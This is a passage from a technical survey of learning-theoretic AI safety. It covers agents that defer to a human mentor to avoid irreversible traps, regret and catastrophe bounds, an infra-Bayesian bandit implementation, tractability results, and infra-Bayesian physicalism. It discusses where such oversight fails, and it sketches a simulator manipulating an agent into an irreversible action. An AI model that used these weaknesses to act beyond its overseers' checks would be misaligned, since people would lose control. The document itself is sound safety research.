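Whenever the agent delegates its preferred action, hypotheses with a total probability of at least $\eta$ imply that the advisor never takes that action. The hypothesis the agent is following also has a probability of at least $\eta$, but it implies that the advisor takes the action with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. The advisor's choice therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. That uncertainty starts at $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$.

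As before, a discount factor of $\gamma$ means an effective lifespan of $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds. For a long enough lifespan and a suitable $\eta$, Kosoy proves that the average regret per round under each hypothesis is at most

$$C\Big(N^6\,\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\varepsilon+A\big)\,(\bar t+1)\,(1-\gamma)\Big)^{1/4}.$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions, $\bar t$ is roughly how many rounds' worth of reward the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\bar t=9$ and $C=1$, the bound falls below 1% for a lifespan of about $5\times10^{16}$ rounds. The probability that the agent delegates more than 820 million times is then at most about 2%, so it would very probably delegate less than once in 50 million rounds. With a million hypotheses, the required lifespan rises to about $3\times10^{47}$ rounds.

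The proof also limits the probability that the agent enters a trap, which is more useful for a safety case. While the true hypothesis remains under consideration, the agent takes only actions that the advisor might really take, so it cannot enter a trap. Averaged over the hypotheses, the probability of ever dropping the true one is at most $\eta(N-1)$. In the example, $\eta$ is about 0.0001, so the average is below 0.1%, and the probability is below 1% even for the least favourable hypothesis. This limit holds however long the agent runs, whereas an ordinary regret bound permits disaster near the end of a run.

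The main obstacle is that a hospital would have to write down a finite list of complete models and show that one of them correctly describes both its patients and its doctors.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of models, which can include every world a computer program could simulate. Their agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models. This is a maximin rule like the infra-Bayesian one, except that the set of environments changes as the agent's beliefs change.

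Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A new treatment has a value of 0.9 under the first model but 0.1 under the second, while the standard treatment has a value of 0.6 under both. With $\beta=0.85$, the agent considers only the first model and picks the new treatment. With $\beta=0.95$, it considers the first two and picks the standard treatment.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. In each round, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever all of the agent's policies have a worst-case value of zero.

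Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor could expect from the same position, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. They give no convergence rate for either result. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap satisfies it easily. A separate theorem provides protection against traps.

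That theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as a fatal overdose. The event must be something that a program of limited running time can recognise from the agent's history and its next action. Let $\mu_E$ be a model that agrees with the true world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and let $w(\mu_E)$ be its prior probability. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at most

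$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

The proof relies on the fact that no evidence can distinguish $\mu_E$ from the true model before $E$ happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed until then. The true model is unlikely ever to lose much of its probability, so if $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ remains among the models the agent considers. Any policy that would immediately cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or lets the mentor decide.

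The designers do not have to define the event or include it in the reward, which partly avoids the values condition. None of the bounds for bandits and episodes does this. However, the designers must choose $\beta$ without knowing $w(\mu_E)$. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires $\beta=0.99999999$. With $\beta=0.99$, the formula gives a limit of 10,000, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model becomes probable. This helps, but it cannot change the ratio between the probabilities of $\mu_E$ and the true model, so an event that takes many bits to describe still needs an extreme $\beta$.

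Even an extremely pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin each round to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever its level of pessimism $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever does something its mentor would never do goes to zero, provided a fast enough program can recognise such actions.

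Computing the probabilities of all these models is intractable unless the class is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

### The probability of no catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues replace the usual sum of rewards with a product. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, even though its average payoff is close to the maximum of 1.

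Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. Total regret must go to zero, not just regret per round. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in practice people see only whether a catastrophe occurred. It learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

To know when to ask, the agent needs a way to apply advice from one case to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in one case is almost as safe in a similar case. Using the mentor's action for case $x'$ in case $x$, instead of the mentor's action for $x$, changes the payoff by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$, where $L$ is a fixed number. For instance, what a doctor does about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot.

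Even under this assumption and with a perfectly safe mentor, the worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the next section from advice about the current one.

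For example, suppose $L=1$ and a million cases fall at random into 10,000 sections. An agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn about no more than a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Each wrong choice adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000. Better planning would not help, because the result holds even if the agent knows every case in advance.

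The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. For example, if a doctor gives a drug whenever a reading exceeds some unknown cut-off, the class of possible policies has a VC dimension of 1. With this measure, the cases must also be spread out, so that an adversary cannot keep choosing the most awkward ones. This assumption is unnecessary if the class is simple by a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

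The algorithm assigns a weight to each candidate policy, lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor, and uses the weights to propose an action. It then finds the most similar earlier case in which the mentor took that action. If that case is similar enough to the current one, the agent acts. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate. The weights limit how many wrong actions the agent takes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

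If $n$ numbers describe each case, regret over $T$ rounds is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the agent asks on the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. With one number per case and a million rounds, the agent adds about 1% to the mentor's risk of catastrophe and asks in about 10% of rounds. With ten numbers per case, the same figures require $10^{42}$ rounds.

A longer run lowers the total risk because the agent knows the run's length from the start. It requires closer matches in a longer run and therefore asks more questions in total. This does not mean that an agent becomes safer merely by continuing past its planned end.

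### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to total reward in worlds with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. Regret is measured against the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that enters a trap in the first round that the mentor would have avoided therefore has regret in every later round.

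The proof divides harm into harm from bad actions in the current state and harm from being in a worse state than the mentor would have reached. Avoiding catastrophe in the strong sense limits both. If the agent has at most a 1% chance over the whole run of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would, it loses at most about 1% of the reward in any round for that reason, so a small total risk adds only a small amount to average regret.

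Total regret and the number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With $n=1$, the average regret and the share of rounds with questions fall to 1% after about $10^8$ rounds. With $n=10$, this takes about $10^{44}$ rounds, and over a million rounds the formula allows questions in more than half of them. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve on asking constantly when $n$ is large. They expect that starting with a set of recorded cases would help considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions.

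Kosoy's bound avoids this dependence on dimension because the agent has finitely many states and can eventually ask about each one. In reality, an agent may never see exactly the same state twice. But Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible policy, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor.

The second agent has an advantage on the values condition because it never observes a reward. Its behaviour is the same whatever the reward is, so the bound holds for any reward that depends on the state and action, including one that nobody has written down. If the state the agent observes contains everything that matters to the hospital, the agent does almost as well as the mentor by the hospital's values.

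Computation remains a problem because the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe may have to keep a weight for each of $(41/\epsilon)^d$ candidate policies, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\epsilon$ is the accuracy with which the candidates approximate the class. For $d=10$, one number per case and a million rounds, there are about $10^{56}$ candidates. The agent also has to measure the similarity of states perfectly, which means always recognising an unfamiliar situation. No existing method does this. If a new kind of patient looks familiar to the agent, it will act without asking.

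| Condition | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues, reward theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Not met: the reward is a known function of the observed state | Partly met: covers harms missing from the reward if a program can recognise them | Met if the observed state includes everything that matters |
| Coverage | Needs the true world and advisor in a finite list | Broad: can include every computable world | Needs reliable similarity between states and a simple mentor policy |
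| Benchmark | Best policy for the true world | The mentor | The mentor |
| Irreversible harm | Met | Met | Met |
| Rate | Explicit growth, but far too slow | No rate for performance, and a risk limit that depends on an unknown prior | Explicit growth, but far too slow in many dimensions |
| Computation | Feasible for small lists | Not met | Not met for rich policy classes |
| Match | Needs separate evidence | Needs separate evidence | Needs separate evidence |

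### What the advisor has to know

Byrnes suspects that arguments from regret bounds move the hard part of a safety problem to where it is easy to miss. In these theorems, much of it is in the assumptions about the human advisor. The theorems assume that the advisor already avoids traps, so nobody has to prove that the agent can recognise one.

Kosoy's version of this assumption requires that the advisor have no chance of taking an action that does permanent harm. Suppose the advisor is a doctor who makes a fatal error once in 100,000 decisions. The agent may learn that the doctor sometimes takes this action, conclude that it is safe, and then take it whenever it seems useful.

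The requirement also applies in every state, including states that no human has ever been in. A hospital can check how its doctors perform with ordinary patients, but their record is weak evidence of what they would do after an AI had run the ward in an unfamiliar way for a year. This problem is likely to arise more often the more the agent's abilities exceed the advisor's.

Byrnes also points out that the human and the AI must share a set of actions and take turns. This suits two users of one keyboard better than a person and a robot cooking together, who have different bodies and act at the same time. The advisor also demonstrates actions, not ways of thinking, so an example of safe typing does nothing to prevent the harmful goals that Byrnes fears an inventive agent might develop.

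Kosoy begins with strong assumptions that keep the core of the problem and then weakens them. An earlier version of delegation required the best action to be the one the user was most likely to take. The 2019 theorem requires only that the advisor sometimes takes the best action and never enters a trap. A later proposal, which puts the Hippocratic principle into practice, also drops the requirement about traps. In this proposal, the user regularly estimates how likely they are to succeed or fail over various periods if they continue alone. The AI draws a few courses of action from its model of what the user might do and takes the one it expects the user to judge most promising.

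If the user has a 1% chance of falling into a trap in the next hour, and the AI picks the best of five samples of the user's behavior, the AI's risk is at most about 5%. The AI should act only when the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk, and otherwise leave the decision to the user. The user no longer has to be perfectly safe, but must estimate their own risk correctly. A reader of Byrnes's essay made this point, and Kosoy largely agreed.

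Byrnes's suspicion about where the difficulty goes is therefore justified, but moving it there can still be worthwhile. A hospital has records of its doctors' mistakes, so it can test an assumption about the doctors more easily than an assumption that no treatment does permanent harm. Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor who acts is easier to trust than one who only watches for danger, because a person may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out by chance. Both arguments are strongest for work that people already do safely, and offer little support for an AI meant to do what no person can.

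### Enlarging a known safe set

In the 2019 theorem, the agent is safe because it takes only actions that the advisor might take. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sketches a way to go further, called Expanding Safety Envelope. The agent starts with a policy that people know to be safe, or with at least one known safe action in every state that it can reach by safe actions. Exploring these may show that other actions are safe, and exploring those may reveal still more.

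For example, suppose a drug does permanent damage only when a blood marker goes above 50, and each extra milligram raises the marker by at most one point. A patient on a safe dose of 10 mg has a reading of 20, so any dose up to 40 mg is also safe. If the reading at 40 mg is only 30, doses up to 60 mg are safe as well. The agent can keep raising the dose in this way as long as the reading is below 50.

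The agent would be compared with the best policy that uses only safe actions it could discover in this way. A second drug might cure the patient completely, but the benchmark excludes it if nothing learned from the first drug can show that the second is safe. This makes the guarantee achievable without an all-knowing advisor, but it means forgoing some opportunities.

A realistic agent can seldom be certain that an action is safe, because a rich set of hypotheses will usually include one in which the next milligram is fatal. Kosoy therefore expects that the agent could discover new safe actions only approximately, and that if it sometimes took risks, guaranteeing any kind of optimality would probably be intractable. As a research direction, Kosoy proposed a more modest guarantee that would begin once the agent's beliefs are close to a simpler set of beliefs under which it could discover safe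 actions step by step, but did not prove one.

Plaut and colleagues also want agents to learn caution without a mentor, and suggest that they could learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. For example, someone who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. Their current model does not include this kind of learning, which would also require dangers to give some warning, as the blood marker does, before the harm becomes permanent.

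## Agents built to the design so far, and the missing efficient algorithms

Most of the agents described so far exist only in theorems. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. Their agent handles stateless problems, in which no action changes the situation in later rounds, with finitely many outcomes. Slot machines are an example. The agent runs easily on problems of this size, but it uses none of the algorithms with proved $\sqrt{T}$ bounds.

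### How the agent stores and updates its beliefs

The agent's beliefs are a finite list of evaluators. Each evaluator consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. It gives a reward function $f$ the value

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

The agent judges a policy by the lowest value that any evaluator on the list gives it. An ordinary probability distribution has $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$. A credal set usually has infinitely many members, but the worst case always occurs at one of its corners, so the agent stores only the corners. For one round on a machine that pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent needs only the distributions for 0.3 and 0.7.

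The offset keeps the agent from abandoning its own plans. Suppose a ball is about to come out of an urn. One evaluator gives red a probability of 0.9, and the other gives it 0.1. Black pays one coin at once. After red, the agent must choose between two bets. Bet A pays 0.5 coins on average if the first evaluator is right and nothing if the second is, while bet B pays 0.4 either way. Before the draw, a plan to take A guarantees

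$$\min(0.9\times0.5+0.1,\;\;0.1\times0+0.9)=0.55$$

coins, and a plan to take B guarantees 0.46. If the agent then saw red and simply conditioned both distributions on it, the worst case would be 0 for A and 0.4 for B, so the agent would switch to B.

The update rule prevents this by remembering what the agent would have earned if the observation had been different. If $L$ is the observed event and $g$ the total reward of a history, each evaluator changes as follows:

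$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big).$$

Here $\mu L$ is the part of $\mu$ that is consistent with the observation, and the term added to $b$ is the expected reward from everything the observation rules out. After the agent sees red, the offsets are 0.1 and 0.9, so the worst cases are still 0.55 for A and 0.46 for B. The agent then rescales all values so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, which does not change their order.

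Updating never adds evaluators to the list, but combining beliefs can. Aryal and colleagues allow weighted mixtures, which average over beliefs as a Bayesian would, and Knightian mixtures, which have no weights and use the worst case among the beliefs. A weighted mixture may need every combination of one evaluator from each belief, so mixing 20 beliefs with two evaluators each can produce about a million evaluators.

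In each round, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a fixed grid, draws an action from the policy with the highest value and updates its beliefs. For slot machines, it only has to store how often it has played each machine and how often that machine has paid out.

### Three checks of the implementation

With a single evaluator, the agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues tested this on four pairs of slot machines, giving both kinds of agent the same possible payout probabilities and the same uniform prior. With matched random seeds, both kinds made identical choices and had identical regret.

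The next experiment has one machine that pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another that pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process picks new probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 coins a round. Aryal and colleagues compared it with classical agents that were each certain that each machine's probability was at a particular end of its range. Some of these agents play the first machine and may earn an average of only 0.3 coins a round. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose the second machine, so the example shows only that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior.

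The paper measures regret against the better machine in the true environment, a more demanding benchmark than the maximin value. If the machines pay 0.7 and 0.4, the infra-Bayesian agent loses 0.3 a round. An agent that always plays the first machine can lose 0.5 a round, when the machines pay 0.3 and 0.8. An agent that plays the first machine in a random 37.5% of rounds loses at most about 0.19 a round on average, but it can guarantee only about 0.36 coins. The infra-Bayesian agent maximises the reward it can guarantee, and this does not minimise its worst-case regret.

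Newcomb's problem tests how the agent behaves when the environment responds to its policy. A transparent box holds one dollar. An opaque box holds ten dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. If it takes only the opaque box with probability $p$, and the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$, its expected reward is

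$$11-10\alpha+(20\alpha-11)\,p.$$

Taking only the opaque box is therefore best when the accuracy is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, it earns nine dollars on average, while taking both boxes earns two. The infra-Bayesian agent consistently chose the better policy. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what they already contain. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, so it recommends taking only the opaque box, and an agent that follows it earns as much as the infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues argue that evidential decision theory reaches this choice for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems. Their agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

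### The trap bandit

The last experiment is the closest to a safety problem. Two machines pay with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, each play of the better-paying machine also has a small chance of costing 1,000 coins. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which machine pays more but, unlike the Bayesian agents, assigns no probability to the world being risky.

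| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the action that looks best. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, this reduced the catastrophe rate only to 64.5%.

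The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each play of the dangerous machine has a 1% chance of catastrophe. If so, the misinformed Bayesian agent usually keeps playing the dangerous machine until a catastrophe occurs or the run ends. Taking a 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is close to the reported rate. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in mostly safe worlds is equivalent to playing the worse machine in 99 of 100 rounds.

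The comparison depends heavily on the Bayesian's prior. If the world is risky with probability $q$, the better-paying machine is worth $0.7-10q$ coins a play and the other is worth 0.3, so a Bayesian avoids the better-paying machine when $q$ is above 4%. A prior of 10% would be badly wrong when 99% of worlds are risky, but it would still make the Bayesian about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds are risky, that caution loses more coins than it saves. The Bayesian's average regret would then be roughly 7 coins, including occasional disasters, against about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

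Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret is still linear. In a safe world, it would lose 0.4 coins a round forever, because it treats the safe and risky worlds as a single law with a maximin value of about 0.3. An algorithm with low regret on a separate law for safe worlds would have to play the better-paying machine often enough to find out whether it is dangerous. In a risky world, 100 such plays would probably cause a catastrophe. The agent is safe here because it does not try to find out whether that machine is dangerous.

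The paper calls the dangerous machine a trap, but the agent continues as before after losing 1,000 coins, so the experiment does not test irreversible harm. The implementation also requires small hypothesis spaces, and work on multi-step problems is still under way.

### An efficient learner for one kind of bandit

Appel and Kosoy proved their general regret bounds without giving efficient algorithms. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gives one for a special class of laws. Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if its computing time is polynomial in the number of rounds $T$ and the length of the problem's description, and its regret grows no faster than $T^c$ for some $c<1$. Without the limit on regret, almost any slow algorithm would qualify, since it could delay each long calculation until enough rounds had passed to keep its computing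 time polynomial.

In their problem, the agent's action is a point in a ball, such as a combination of drug doses, and the outcome is a point in another ball. Each law is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome, and the reward is linear too. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of the combinations of action and average outcome it considers possible. It plays the action with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid starts small and leaves out many bad outcomes, so untested actions look attractive.

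In a simple version, the learner repeats each action for a block of $n$ rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about $\ln n$ enlargements can occur, and each loses at most $n$ rounds of reward. In the other blocks, random noise in the average adds about $1/\sqrt n$ of regret per round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret is therefore of order $n+T/\sqrt n$. Choosing $n$ to minimize this gives about $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 for a million rounds. A better version checks the average after every outcome and stops repeating the action as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough. This reduces the regret to order $\sqrt T$, or 1,000 for a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

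The hard computational step is finding the action with the best worst case, because it nests a minimisation over outcomes inside a maximisation over actions. Kosoy and Pathak turn the inner minimisation into a maximisation, which leaves a single maximisation problem with a few quadratic constraints. A known algorithm solves this problem in polynomial time.

Slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the actions form a general polytope, or if the equations let the action, the outcome and the unknown parameters multiply one another. The simplex matters because its points are the possible ways to divide probability among finitely many outcomes. But NP-hardness is about how the time needed to solve the hardest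 cases grows with the size of the problem, so a problem with four outcomes may still be easy.

In all these cases planning is hard, meaning that even an agent that knew the true law could not, in general, find the best action efficiently. A fast planner would not be enough either, because Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class of laws for which planning is easy but learning is hard. They leave open whether their techniques extend to the general theory, so the bound for episodic reinforcement learning still has no efficient algorithm.

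### Planning with traps

Irreversible harm makes planning harder for ordinary Bayesian agents too. If no action can cause such harm, an agent can experiment until it knows which hypothesis is true and then follow the best policy for that hypothesis. If an experiment might cause it, the agent has to compare sequences of experiments under all its hypotheses before it acts. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, even approximating the policy that does best on average across those hypotheses is then NP-hard. How close an efficient algorithm could get is an open question.

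Kosoy suggests a metacognitive agent, which can learn by running programs and observing their output as well as by acting in the world. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent could learn about computations by trial and error and use this knowledge to plan in a world where trial and error is dangerous. In 2023, this was a research direction with several possible starting points.

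### The search for a language of hypotheses

An efficient agent also needs a suitable set of hypotheses. Researchers already have efficient learners for worlds with few states, and for larger worlds whose behaviour depends linearly on known features. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, these classes of worlds exclude traps, usually do not favour simple hypotheses and are too limited to describe the real world. Kosoy is looking for a "frugal universal prior". It should favour simple hypotheses and be rich enough for realistic models, and the best policy for each hypothesis should be computable in polynomial time. If there are no traps, an efficient algorithm should also be able to learn the class with a good regret bound.

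Such a prior would have to exploit the structure of the world. A single table for a hospital ward with ten patients, each in one of ten conditions, needs ten billion states, but a separate table for each patient needs only ten, or 100 in total. If the patients don't affect each other, combining the best policy for each patient gives the best policy for the ward.

One of Kosoy's candidate languages, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds large worlds with two operations. One combines parts that do not interact, such as the ten patients. The other arranges processes by time scale, so that a weekly treatment plan could set the aims of hourly decisions. The time to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the length of the description. However, two patients who need the same nurse do interact, and the language would need another operation to describe them. In 2023, Kosoy listed new operations,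 regret bounds and an infra-Bayesian version as work still to do.

Another candidate, string machines, assembles automata from diagrams. The full language can express any computer program, which makes it too powerful to work with, so researchers would have to find a restricted version that is still expressive enough. A third, infra-Bayesian logic, would describe laws in a language that combines logic with imprecise probabilities. Some of its operations are not continuous, so its statements lack a fully defined meaning. Participants in the SERI MATS research programme report in *Infra-Bayesian Logic* that none of the several mathematical settings they examined fixed this.

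### Learning from partial predictions

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler question, how fast a learner can discover a rule that only partly determines what happens. One of the paper's examples is a car whose motion obeys physics while its driver may do anything. In each round, the learner sees a situation $x$ and predicts a set $\alpha$ of possible outcomes. If $y$ is the actual outcome and $h^*(x)$ the set that the true rule allows, the prediction is correct when

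$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

The learner makes a mistake if it excludes what happens or includes something the rule forbids. Always predicting that anything may happen is therefore not a safe strategy.

Kosoy proves that when the set of possible outcomes is finite, every hypothesis class falls into one of three groups. Over $N$ rounds, the lowest achievable number of mistakes either stays below a constant, grows roughly as $\sqrt N$, or equals $N$ in the worst case. Classical online learning with complete rules has no $\sqrt N$ group.

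A version of one of Kosoy's examples shows where the square root comes from. Suppose exactly one drug on an unlimited list always raises blood pressure, while each of the others may or may not do so, without any pattern. A learner can predict "either" for the first $m$ uses of a drug and then, if blood pressure has risen every time, start predicting "a rise". The learner makes $m$ mistakes on the special drug. It makes at most one mistake on each other drug, and only after more than $m$ uses, so it makes at most $N/m$ mistakes on those drugs over $N$ rounds. The sum $m+N/m$ is smallest when $m=\sqrt N$. With that choice, the learner makes at most about 2,000 mistakes over a million rounds.

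Partial rules can also be much harder to learn than complete ones. With a million complete rules and two possible outcomes, a classical learner makes fewer than 20 mistakes, because it can predict what the majority of the remaining rules predict, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With a million partial rules, it may make as many as 999,999 mistakes, though this takes about a trillion rounds.

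The theory helps explain how fast an agent could learn a law, but it covers only prediction, so the agent takes no actions. It assumes that one of the rules is exactly true, and each rule specifies a set of outcomes rather than a set of probability distributions. Kosoy reports that early attempts to drop the assumption of a true rule suggest the classical methods don't work here. The paper also gives no efficient algorithm. Its general method for large classes builds an enormous number of artificial rules and keeps a weight for each.

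### People and money

Very few people have worked on these problems full time. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for a year's funding to hire a third researcher at CORAL, whose team then consisted of Kosoy and Appel. CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The request raised nothing. It is undated, but probably from around 2025, since most of the funders it lists also appear in the acknowledgements of Kosoy's and Appel's papers from that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $140,000 for CORAL, about 0.4% of the $34.3 million it recommended in total.

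The number of contributors has since grown somewhat. Pathak gave CORAL as an affiliation in October 2026, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Coefficient Giving funded the work on efficient bandits. Aryal and 14 co-authors built their agent through SPAR, a mentoring programme. Some progress also comes from mainstream learning theory. Kosoy presented the work on ambiguous learning at COLT, the field's main conference, on 30 June 2026, and Liu and colleagues presented their algorithm for games against unseen opponents there the next day, according to the *Conference Program*.

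### What AI-written proofs can speed up

Kosoy and Pathak say they proved the hardness results and the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly themselves, over a few months of work that included brainstorming with AI models. Given their notes, GPT 6 Astra improved the bound to $\sqrt T$, the best possible growth rate up to logarithmic factors.

That problem was already precisely stated, so the AI only had to find a better solution. Several other open problems in the infra-Bayesian programme are also precisely stated, such as whether an efficient algorithm can attain the episodic regret bound, or how closely one can approximate the best plan when there are traps. AI could settle these questions quickly, although it may find that some have no efficient algorithm.

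The frugal universal prior is a different kind of problem, because nobody has yet defined it. A candidate must be rich enough to describe the real world, which a proof checker cannot verify. AI can still help by eliminating candidates. If a model proves that planning in a proposed language is NP-hard, researchers can drop or restrict the language before working on it for months. Kosoy judges a starting assumption by whether it leads to a rich and useful theory, and AI could help researchers develop enough of the theory to tell sooner.

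Choosing among the surviving candidates requires judging which of them describe the real world well enough. In the work on efficient bandits, Kosoy's 2024 thesis supplied the general framework, and the AI improved a bound within it. For now, the choice of definitions depends on the few people who know the subject well.

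## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: what it defines and what has been proved

The hypotheses behind all the bounds so far describe the world from the agent's point of view, by specifying which observations may follow which actions. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel proposed in 2021, hypotheses instead describe a physical universe, and the agent is one of the computations that universe runs. Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism to bring it closer to the vocabulary of academic philosophy.

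### A world that contains the agent

A Cartesian agent stands apart from its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. It cannot use a theory of physics alone as a hypothesis, because physics describes fields and particles rather than the pixels of the agent's camera. It also needs bridge rules, which translate the state of the universe into the agent's observations and the agent's actions into changes in the universe. Kosoy told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that physicists can have a simple and elegant theory of everything, but that the translation from quantum fields to what a camera records is monstrously complicated.

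This matters for learners that give shorter hypotheses higher prior probability. Kosoy and Appel argue that the effect is larger for practical learners than for a Solomonoff predictor, which makes only about as many mistakes as the true hypothesis has bits. In a known bound for Thompson sampling on slot machines, the number of rounds required grows with the square of the initial uncertainty in bits, so doubling the uncertainty quadruples the time. In the password game, the learning time grows exponentially.

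Bridge rules also distort which hypotheses look simple. Suppose a towel covers the agent's camera, and the agent considers the hypothesis that physics changes whenever every pixel is black. This exception is easy to describe in terms of pixels. If it takes 10 extra bits and each bit halves a hypothesis's weight, the agent gives the hypothesis about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. Describing the exception in terms of particles requires specifying one camera among everything in the universe. If that takes 1,000 extra bits, the hypothesis gets about $10^{-301}$ of the weight of ordinary physics, which is much closer to the weight a scientist would give it.

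A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot treat the fact that evolution explains how thinking creatures arose as evidence for evolution. It is also vulnerable to manipulation by a powerful agent in a hypothetical universe, which could simulate the Cartesian agent's surroundings and give the simulation very simple bridge rules. If the resulting hypothesis is 30 bits shorter than the true one, it gets about a billion times more weight. The Cartesian agent then becomes almost certain that it is in the simulation, and the simulator can choose what the agent expects to happen after some irreversible action.

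### Hypotheses about programs and physics

The theory begins with a finite set of programs. A computational universe $y$ assigns an output to every program, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all such assignments. With 20 programs that each output one bit, $\Gamma$ has about a million members. Only one of them is correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which. (Some programs never stop and have no output. The theory assigns them one anyway, which does no harm because no observation could contradict it.)

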